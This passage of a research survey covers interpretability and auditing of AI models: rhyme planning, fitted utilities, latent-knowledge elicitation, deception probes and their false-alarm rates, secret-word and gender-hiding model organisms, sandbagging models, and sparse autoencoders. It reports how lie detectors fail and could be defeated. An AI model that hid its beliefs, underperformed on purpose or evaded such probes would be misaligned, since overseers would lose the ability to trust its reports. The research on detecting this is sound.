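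That measure doesn't quite match the training reward, which deducted 0.1 for every step. The path channels don't represent length. The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes because a shorter path finishes connecting first, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer one. An investigator who searched the path channels for a stored preference for short routes would find none, even though the agent reliably behaves as if it had one.

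### Rhymes in language models

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyming word before it starts writing the line that will end with it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model ended the next line with "starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the newline token, before the model had written any of the second line.

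Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these two features and added one for "green" at each position in the text in turn. The final word changed only when they did this at the newline. The plan also affected the middle of the line, which changed to lead up to "habit" when they suppressed the "rabbit" features. When they injected a word into each of 25 randomly sampled poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. After a first line ending in "light", for instance, injecting "rabbit" produced "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme.

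*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports finding features for planned rhyme words in Claude 3.5 Haiku in only about half of the poems studied. Either the tools missed some, or the model doesn't always plan.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, a larger and newer model, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Their tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns an activation into text and the text back into an activation. The text for the activation at the newline mentioned "rabbit" several times. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then converted both versions of the text back into activations and steered the model with the difference between the two.

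With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the success rate at only about 50%, and some of the lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the newline activation with the edited version didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, though it consistently did in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They suggest that the plan in Opus may matter most at a different layer or be spread over several tokens, or that their tool may reconstruct it imperfectly. The steering results show that something at the newline influences the rhyme, but steering gave much less control than the Sokoban edits did.

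### How widespread is this planning?

Other groups have tested open models, with mixed results. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, examined three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the newline predicted the coming rhyme much better than a probe at the next position did. On that evidence alone, all three models seem to plan.

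Ma and Rui then patched in the newline activation from a couplet with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, switched to the new rhyme, in up to 63% of samples. The other models kept using the last word of the first line, which they could attend to at any later point. Their newline activations contained information about the rhyme but had almost no effect on the rhyme they produced. In Gemma, the influence moved from the rhyme word to the newline around layer 30, and five attention heads were responsible for most of this shift. Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as big but showed no such shift, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

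Planning a final word is also different from writing a line that leads up to it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used steering to change the rhymes that Qwen-3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters produced, then removed the last word from the steered lines and had the models finish them without steering. They returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. The test used only couplets the models had rhymed successfully, which inflates this figure. The result still suggests that the earlier words did little to prepare for the new ending, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku did seem to prepare for its ending.

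*What's the plan?* (2026) reports a more positive result for question answering. Steering a model towards a particular noun as its answer also affected the article it wrote before the noun. This held for all 23 models tested, so some planning a word or so ahead may be common even in models that don't plan rhymes at the newline.

For very small models, the evidence of planning is mostly negative. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In one experiment, he added a feature for a new rhyme word at the newline. The model almost always began the line with that word, without changing the rhyme. In another, he replaced the newline's activations at every layer with those from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin regards this as a limit on how far the Claude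 result generalises, not a refutation of it, which seems right given how much smaller his models are.

How far ahead a model plans also depends on the task. *Language Model Planning from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much small models' activations reveal about the tokens they will write later. The activations were informative mainly about the next token on tasks that depended mostly on local grammar, but they also carried information about later tokens on tasks that required looking further ahead, such as finding a path through a graph. The models also kept information about correct answers that they didn't give.

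### Utilities fitted to choices

A plan for a rhyme lasts for one line. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences that hold across many questions. They described pairs of outcomes to language models, asked which outcome each model preferred, and fitted a utility to every outcome. In their statistical model, the utility of an outcome x varies randomly around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

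P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both variances are 1 and the means differ by 1, the model should choose the better outcome about 76% of the time. A set of utilities can fit the choices well only if they are fairly consistent. A model that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would fit badly. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' choices fitted better, and that linear probes could predict the fitted utilities from the models' activations.

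The main objection is that the choices may depend on how the question is worded. A forced choice between two options can't record indifference, and the model may favour whichever option comes first. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders to control for order, but other changes in wording could still matter. If rewording the question changes the ranking, the utilities partly describe a response to the prompt. A probe trained on those utilities would have the same problem, however accurately it predicted them.

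Predicting a utility with a probe also doesn't show that the model uses it. Ma and Rui's probes found rhyme information that most of their models did not use, and the same could be true here. A stronger test would fit the utilities under one wording, edit the direction the probe found, and check whether the model's choices change as predicted under other wordings and in tasks where it has to act.

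### Targets and standing objectives

Most of the successful edits in this section changed a target the network held for a single task. The cheese channels hold the cheese's position in the current maze, and the newline activation holds a word for the current couplet. A standing objective, such as the chocolate model's aim of pleasing reward models, would persist across tasks and help determine which targets the model adopts. Someone who read "add chocolate" from that model's activations while it was writing a recipe would have found the target but not the reason for it.

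Of these studies, the work on the Sokoban agent comes closest to locating both. The agent's activations contain its plan, which is new for each level. The weights that build the plan are the same in every level and always work to connect boxes to targets. Taufeeque and colleagues understood those weights well enough to strengthen them by a factor of 1.4 and get an agent trained on 10×10 boards to solve a 40×40 level. But the agent only ever plays Sokoban, so its standing objective and its task are practically the same.

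A language model does thousands of different tasks, and its behaviour may not come from a single objective. Even the maze network switched between the cheese and the corner depending on the layout, and Mini and colleagues describe it as having several goals that depend on context. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the Jacobian lens, which lists words an activation makes a model more likely to say, picked up "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit reward models' biases. Such a word is initial evidence, but to show that it reflects a standing objective, researchers would need to find the same representation in many unrelated tasks and show that editing it changes the model's behaviour in all of them. Taufeeque and colleagues are confident that their Sokoban agent optimises a goal internally, but they consider it unresolved whether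 modern AI agents do.

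## Extracting what a model knows but does not say

It may be easier to find out what a model knows than what it wants, because people can check many facts for themselves. Finding out what it knows becomes difficult when only the model is in a position to know the facts.

In the diamond-vault example, Christiano and colleagues describe an obvious remedy and how it could fail. The AI's developers could add a "reporter", a second output that draws on the same computation as the AI's camera predictions and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train it on scenes that people fully understand, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is easy to see, hoping that it would also answer honestly about scenes people can't follow.

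Two different reporters would pass this training. A "direct translator" puts what the AI has worked out about the diamond into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the footage and answers with that. They agree on every training scene. But if a robber later fools the camera so well that a person would notice nothing, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". Mistakes in the human labels would make the problem worse, because only the human simulator would reproduce them and get a perfect score.

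One proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* is to reward reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. Two worlds could produce identical footage even if the diamond is safe in one and a thief has hacked the camera and taken it in the other. The human simulator must give the same answers in both because it relies only on the footage. A reporter whose answers differ must be using other information, though not necessarily the truth about the diamond.

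In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of the problem. Their example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from measurements such as temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Its developers can mark its answers about these measurements, but not its answers about sunshine, which they have no record of. The theorem is that no feedback-based training method that depends only on the agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even when all the feedback is correct, because an agent that simulates the evaluator could always score just as well. Such training might still usually produce honest agents, and the theorem doesn't cover methods that look inside the agent.

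### Linear probes

The simplest such method is a linear probe. To build one that detects whether a statement is true, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Collect statements with known truth values, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan".
2. Run the model on each statement and record the activation φ at one layer, often at the last token.
3. Find a list of weights θ and a constant b that make p = σ(θ·φ + b) close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones.
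4. Test the probe on new statements.

Here θ·φ multiplies each number in the activation by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ converts the total into a probability, so a total of 2 becomes 0.88 and a total of −2 becomes 0.12. Fitting θ doesn't change the model's own weights. A common shortcut is to skip the fitting and use the difference between the average activations of true and false statements as θ.

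Barez and colleagues describe how probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used it to catalogue what networks represent, such as syntactic categories and sentence length. Truth is harder to probe for, because the labels come from people. As in the reporter problem, a probe trained on facts that people already know might find a direction for what is true or a direction for what people think is true, and both would fit the training data equally well.

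### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method intended to work without labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

CCS turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, one that ends in "Yes" (x⁺) and one that ends in "No" (x⁻). It records the model's activation for each. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text, so that a probe can't succeed merely by noticing the last word. Finally, it looks for a probe that makes the sum of two penalties small:

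consistency = [ p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)) ]²

confidence = [ min( p(x⁺), p(x⁻) ) ]²

If the probe gives 0.9 to the "Yes" text and 0.2 to the "No" text for the question "Are cats mammals?", the consistency penalty is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, the confidence penalty is 0.2² = 0.04, and the total is 0.05. A probe that gave 0.5 to both texts would have no consistency penalty, but its confidence penalty would be 0.25. A probe that gave 0 to both would have no confidence penalty, but its consistency penalty would be 1. To answer the question, CCS averages 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which gives a probability of 0.85 for "Yes".

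If the two numbers are swapped, so that the probe gives 0.2 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No", the total penalty is still 0.05. CCS can therefore sort statements into two groups without identifying which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored both ways of assigning "true" and "false" to the groups and kept the better result, but they also sketched a way to choose between them without labels.

The researchers tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, leaving one model out of the averages because it had trained on most of the datasets. CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer. Ordinary probes trained with labels reached 83.7%. In another test, the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This cut the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed above 80%.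 The researchers had hoped for this sort of result, but the evidence comes largely from UnifiedQA, because most of the other models resisted the misleading prompts even without CCS.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the two penalties have no special connection to knowledge. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the word "banana", both penalties are exactly zero if the probe gives 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text whenever the property holds, and the reverse whenever it doesn't. The proof shows only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues also checked whether CCS finds them.

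Researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The CCS probes' accuracy at telling good reviews from bad ones fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of the probes predicted the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

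According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect later unsupervised methods to have similar problems, particularly in distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it is simulating would know.

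Levinstein and Herrmann's *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) found that existing probes failed to generalise in very basic ways, for instance to statements containing "not". It also argued that such methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if language models have beliefs.

### Models that know better than they answer

To check whether a probe tracks a model's knowledge or its answers, researchers need a model that gives wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. Probes could usually read the correct answer from the activations even when the model gave the wrong one, so they can detect more than the answer the model is about to give. These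 may be fairly easy cases, though, because a model that makes errors by rule may compute the right answer in order to produce the wrong one.

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted a technique from criminal investigations. In a concealed information test, an investigator shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to it. Dingeto gave models multiple-choice questions and recorded an activation x at the last token of each option. For questions the model could answer, he computed

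w = average of ( x for the correct option − mean x for the wrong options )

For a new question, the option whose activation points furthest along w is the one the model apparently recognises as correct.

When prompts told eight models to contradict what they knew, this method identified the correct option 70% to 87% of the time. On questions the models couldn't answer, it did so only 28% to 40% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Its accuracy was 85% on a model that Dingeto had trained to underperform on purpose.

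The method could be most useful for checking "unlearning", which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. After unlearning, the readings fell to about the level seen on questions the model could never answer. A developer could therefore tell whether a model is refusing to answer or is unable to. But other researchers have found that a little further training can bring back some unlearned knowledge, so a low reading doesn't mean the knowledge is gone from the weights.

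### Deception probes and false alarms

A probe that catches lies in general would be more useful than one that needs a list of possible answers. To build a general one, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) gave a model true statements with instructions to be honest or to deceive, and trained a linear probe to distinguish the two conditions. The probe scores a new reply by averaging its output over all the reply's tokens. They set the threshold so that the probe would flag 1% of ordinary, harmless replies, and reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive ones.

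In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across replies, when it should have used one average score per reply. With this corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies in a role-playing dataset at the same false-alarm rate.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate is a problem if lies are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 replies are lies. The corrected probe would catch about 73 of them and raise about 999 false alarms, so only about 7% of its alarms would be real. That may be accurate enough for deciding which transcripts to read more closely, but not for accusing a model of lying.

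Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on a wider range of lies in the Liars' Bench benchmark. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) explains that one part counts a reply as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. This definition excludes honest mistakes. Other parts use models trained to lie. Deception probes and a method based on follow-up questions were both close to chance in many of these settings.

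Some of the labels may also be wrong. In one setting, a model counts as lying if it answers a question correctly under harmless phrasings and incorrectly under a harmful one. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key, and it disagreed with the key for 34% of the replies labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. The checking model makes mistakes too, but wrong labels would make even a perfect lie detector look less accurate than it is.

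A deeper problem is that a model trained to say false things may not be lying. If developers fine-tune a model to claim that the sky is green, it may come to believe this or learn the reply as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues looked at seven families of openly available model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. They therefore trained 13 of their own, all reasoning models whose chain of thought states the hidden belief. One model writes in its reasoning that the user is female, and it uses feminine forms when it translates the user's words into French, but it denies having any information about the user's gender when asked.

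They compared four detectors on these models and on models that merely had prompts telling them to lie:

- The Apollo probe follows Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method.
- The did-you-lie probe asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activation at its yes-or-no answer. Its training data includes models that lied and then denied it.
- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the lie and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of "yes" and "no".
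- The chain-of-thought judge is another language model that reads the reasoning and the reply.

The three detectors that don't read the reasoning had the following results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
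|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe still ranked trained lies above honest replies fairly often, with an AUROC of 0.75, but the threshold set on ordinary chats hardly separated them. Poor calibration therefore explains part of the failure. An auditor of a real model would face the same problem, because they would have no labelled lies for setting a better threshold.

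When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt to produce the same lies about the user's gender, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions were again near chance, so they seem to detect this kind of lie poorly whether prompting or fine-tuning produces it. The did-you-lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted lies, which suggests that fine-tuning did weaken its signal.

The chain-of-thought judge did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison is rather unfair, because the researchers kept only examples in which the chain of thought revealed the belief.

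Across 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors worked better on prompted lies from more capable models. Nobody knows yet whether this is also true of trained lies.

When Cooney and colleagues trained the Apollo probe on a more varied set of instructions, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Accuracy improved for some models and got much worse for others. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for probes targeted at particular kinds of deception.

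### Simply asking

White-box methods take more work than a conversation, so they should find something that a conversation doesn't. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The word never appeared in the training data, so the model had to infer it. Both black-box and white-box methods recovered the word.

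The team made the test harder in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). They added a model that acts as if it knows the user's gender but denies knowing it, and another that obeys encoded instructions without revealing them. A smaller language model served as the auditor and had to guess each secret.

The best method was to write the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. This prefilling, and a version in which the model writes the user's side of the conversation, let the auditor succeed over 90% of the time with the gender and encoded-instruction models. White-box tools that turn activations into words or features also helped, but less. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its activations may contain little trace of it. Almost nothing worked well on the secret word when the auditor asked for it directly,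 apparently because training had suppressed that English word. Prefilling worked better when the auditor asked for the word in another language.

An earlier draft of the same paper reported a larger advantage for white-box tools. Cywiński and colleagues had trained the secret-word model without any unrelated conversations, which biased its activations towards the secret everywhere. Adding ordinary chat data removed much of the advantage. Secrets planted by narrow fine-tuning can therefore be unrealistically easy to read from a model's activations.

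Models released with political censorship offer a more natural test. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) uses 90 questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and Falun Gong. Chinese Qwen3 models often give false answers to these questions but sometimes give true ones, so they evidently have some of the knowledge.

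The researchers showed each model its own answer as if another model had written it, and asked whether the answer was accurate. This worked almost as well as having an uncensored model judge the answers. Probes did worse on the larger model and about equally well on the smaller one, but used much less compute. The wording of the question mattered a lot. When the researchers asked the smaller model directly whether its last answer contained inaccuracies, it answered yes more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

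Fine-tuning the smaller model on general honesty data raised the share of known facts it revealed over ten attempts from 26% to 73%. None of that data concerned the censored topics, so the facts must have come from the model. Other successful methods seem to work by disrupting the censorship. For example, filling the prompt with earlier question-and-answer pairs helped even when the pairs were unrelated to truthfulness. No method eliminated false answers.

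Questioning a model can also produce false alarms. Cooney and colleagues asked ordinary Llama 3.3 70B about hidden behaviours it had not been trained to have, and it falsely confessed 17.5% to 20% of the time, depending on the behaviour. Two Qwen models did so at most 2.5% of the time. Many model organisms are built on Llama 3.3 70B, so a failure to get a confession from one of them may be weak evidence about the questioning method.

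In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured when examining a model's internals helps predict its behaviour. They fine-tuned 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, such as one based on whether logging is off and how high a risk estimate is. Some of the models explained their rule truthfully, some gave no explanation and some described a false rule. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

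When the model's explanations were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box method. When they were missing or false, methods that measure how sensitive the decision is to each part of the input improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Vocabulary lenses, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. White-box methods may therefore be most valuable when a model's explanations are unreliable, which is the case that matters most for hidden objectives. However, the gain in this test was small.

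### Does the model believe or use what a probe finds?

A probe can classify a statement as true from a model's activations even if the model doesn't believe it. The probe may, for example, be tracking someone else's opinion or the answer the model is about to give. In one of Dingeto's checks, a probe with an accuracy of 0.985 fell to chance once the test separated the model's belief from its output. His own method passed the same check.

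A deception probe may also learn to recognise the instruction instead of the lie, because its training examples differ in whether the instructions ask for honesty or deception. This might partly explain why such probes do poorly on models that lie without being told to. But Casademunt and colleagues trained probes on pairs that differed only in the instruction, and these still worked on censored answers, which involved no instruction to deceive. Those probes had therefore learned to detect more than the instruction.

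In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned 20 copies of a model, each to hide one of five secret words, and trained probes to identify the word from the activations. The probes were nearly perfect and worked even when the conversation had nothing to do with the secret. But the training and test examples came from the same copies, so the probes could have learned to recognise the copy instead of the word. A better test would use copies the probes weren't trained on.

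Being able to read information from a model also doesn't show that the model uses it, as with Ma and Rui's rhyme probes. Zhong and colleagues found that most of the white-box readings from their decision models mainly reflected which facts were in the input and their values, whether or not the decision depended on them.

To test whether the model uses his recognition direction, Dingeto added it to the activations for a wrong option. The model chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% with random directions of the same size and 0% with a direction that simply promotes the option's letter. This is good evidence that the recognition direction affects the answer through something like recognition. But adding it failed to change the answer in about four cases out of five, so the model presumably relies on other information as well.

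Researchers could strengthen the case that a model holds a belief by checking whether the same reading predicts its behaviour in unrelated tasks. Cooney and colleagues did a version of this by giving their gender models new tasks in which the user's gender mattered but the question didn't mention it. The models based on the newer of two Qwen versions behaved as trained in 78% of cases. This supports the claim that they hold the belief, but it also exposes a circularity, because researchers must establish what a model believes before they can label a statement as a lie, and that takes a lie detector of some kind. Their test cases therefore leave out beliefs too well hidden for them to verify.

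For the same reason, Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with probability of at least 95%". They think detectors are more likely to help as one auditing tool among several. None of their models had been trained against a detector, and Dingeto accepts that a model trained to disguise what it recognises could defeat his detector.

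## Reading activations through sparse features and vocabulary lenses

A probe can find only what its builder knows how to label. An auditor looking for a hidden objective usually has no labelled examples of it, because they don't know what it is. Sparse autoencoders and vocabulary lenses don't need labelled examples. They turn an activation into a list of concepts or words that the auditor can check for anything unexpected.

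### How a sparse autoencoder works

Models seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons, which would explain why single neurons respond to several unrelated ones. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo this overlap. It is a small network that researchers train on activations collected while a language model reads a lot of text. Its first half takes an activation x and computes a strength aᵢ for every feature in a large dictionary. Its second half adds up the features' directions dᵢ in proportion to those strengths:

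a = JumpReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest alone, so most features end up with a strength of zero. An activation may have a few thousand numbers, while the dictionary may have anything from tens of thousands of features to a million. Training adjusts W, b, the thresholds and the directions to make this total small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

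The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, where λ sets how much each active feature adds to the loss. If λ is 0.1 and two features reconstruct an activation with an error of 0.50, the loss is 0.70. A third feature that cut the error to 0.45 would raise the loss to 0.75, so training would favour leaving it out.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this penalty and note that it is the same for one feature active on 10% of tokens as for ten features active on 1% each. Training can therefore produce some features that are active very often and are hard to interpret. The team removed most of them by adding a term that grows with the square of a feature's frequency, which made the reconstructions slightly worse.

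Training identifies each feature only by a number. To label a feature, researchers collect passages where it is strongly active, weakly active or inactive, and prompt a language model to describe what distinguishes the passages where it is active. They then have a model use this description to estimate the feature's activity on other passages, and check how well the estimates match the ranking of those passages by actual activity.

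Labels can still be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that picked out places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989. Its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so someone searching the labels for "Italy" would have missed it.

### Tracing one feature's effect on another

A list of active features doesn't show how the model uses them. To show this, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which map how features affect one another and the output on a single prompt.

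The graphs rely on a relative of the SAE called a cross-layer transcoder. While an SAE reconstructs the activation it receives, a cross-layer transcoder's features read the residual stream at one layer and help reconstruct the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. As with an SAE, the loss combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty. Researchers can then run a "replacement model", in which these features stand in for the MLPs. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts.

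That isn't close enough for studying a particular prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues add back whatever the features failed to reconstruct, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. They also hold the attention patterns fixed. Each feature's input, before its threshold, is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The contribution of a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

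where a(s) is the source's strength and w(s→t) adds up all the direct paths from the source's output to the target's input. If a "Texas" feature had a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it would contribute 2. Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections. The standard pruning removes about nine nodes in ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

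Lindsey and colleagues used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". A shortcut also runs from "Dallas" to "Austin" without going through "Texas". To check that the original model uses the Texas step, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

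Without a check like this, a graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, because it describes the replacement model. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those prompts.

Fixing the attention patterns also hides part of the computation. When the 18-layer model completed the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" after being given the N, the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affected where the model attended. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention patterns. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have rebuilt the basic method for small open models.

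### Do sparse features help in practice?

Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check an SAE's dictionary against. In 2025, two teams therefore tested whether SAEs could beat simpler methods at a practical task.

Smith and colleagues trained detectors on activations from Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, to identify prompts whose author wants help with something harmful. The training prompts included jailbreaks, text meant to get around a model's refusals. The test prompts came from other datasets and used new jailbreaks. Some contained a harmful request but only asked the model to do something harmless with it, such as list synonyms for its key words.

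An ordinary linear probe, which can use every number in the activation, coped with new kinds of prompts better than a detector built from a few clean concepts, although the team had expected the reverse. The probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompts and 0.999 on the new ones. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. About 20 features together could, and they did well on similar prompts but distinctly worse on the new ones. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

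Part of the problem is that SAEs discard information. A linear probe trained on the reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activation x performed 0.048 worse on the new prompts, but only 0.002 worse on familiar ones.

Kantamneni and colleagues ran a much broader test, with 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. Five baselines used the raw activations: logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe), regression on the activations' main components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The SAE probes used up to 128 features, chosen by how much their average activity differed between the two classes.

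For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. When training data was plentiful, an SAE probe did best on validation data in 14 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement when examples were scarce or one class was rare. In a direct comparison with logistic regression, they also didn't help when some labels were wrong.

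SAE probes also often did worse than logistic regression when the test prompts differed from the training prompts. In one task, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" in English prompts with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test prompts into French, the feature wasn't active on the phrase at all, and its AUROC fell to 0.64.

Weak baselines can make SAEs look better than they are. On 19.6% of datasets, probes that pooled SAE features over all of a prompt's tokens beat baselines that used only the last token. That figure fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also use every token. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* calls these results "substantially more negative" than those the same researchers had posted a few months earlier, and says reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to whether an SAE is useful.

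Both teams did find SAEs helpful for spotting flaws in datasets. Smith and colleagues noticed that a question-mark feature separated their harmless prompts from their harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed this before training the linear probes, so some of the probes' success was due to the SAE. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that they could expose the same sort of flaw with a linear probe, by running it over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and looking at where it was most active.

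After these and other negative results, the DeepMind team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority, though it kept them as a tool. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, thinks the probing results are evidence about interpretability in general more than about SAEs. He argues that even an SAE that broke activations down perfectly might not produce better classifiers, because the tests concern whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. A member of the DeepMind team replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so if linear probes work on that task and SAEs don't, that still counts against SAEs.

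Marks thinks interpretability is most valuable when researchers can't collect data that isolates the property they are worried about. For example, suppose a classifier guesses people's professions from short biographies and relies partly on gender. If every woman in the training data is a nurse and every man a professor, the training labels can't separate gender from profession, but a researcher could read descriptions of the classifier's features and remove the gender features by hand. Marks admits that this task was easier than he had thought, because deleting gendered words did well on it. He also accepts that people who hoped for a complete and accurate breakdown of a model's computation should now be much less hopeful.

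Another commenter on the DeepMind post objected that a linear probe learns the benchmark's definition of harmful intent, while the model may use a slightly different concept. An SAE that captured the model's own concept would do worse on the benchmark but might predict the model's refusals better.

Marks has a point about hidden objectives, because nobody can train a linear probe for an aim they haven't thought of, and so the strongest baseline in these tests is unavailable. But the same results make it risky for an auditor to conclude much from finding no feature for a hidden objective, since a dictionary can lose the information that matters, split a concept by language or give it a misleading label.

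### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

Vocabulary lenses avoid the labelling problem by using the model's own tokens as labels. The simplest is the logit lens. At the end of its computation, a model rescales the last activation and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which gives every token a score. The logit lens does this to an activation h from a middle layer:

logit lens(h) = W_U norm(h)

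The logit lens shows what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. It works fairly well in late layers. Earlier layers seem to represent concepts along different directions, so the lens often gives gibberish there.

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It adds a correction for what the remaining layers do on average:

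1. Run the model on about a thousand ordinary texts, each 128 tokens long.
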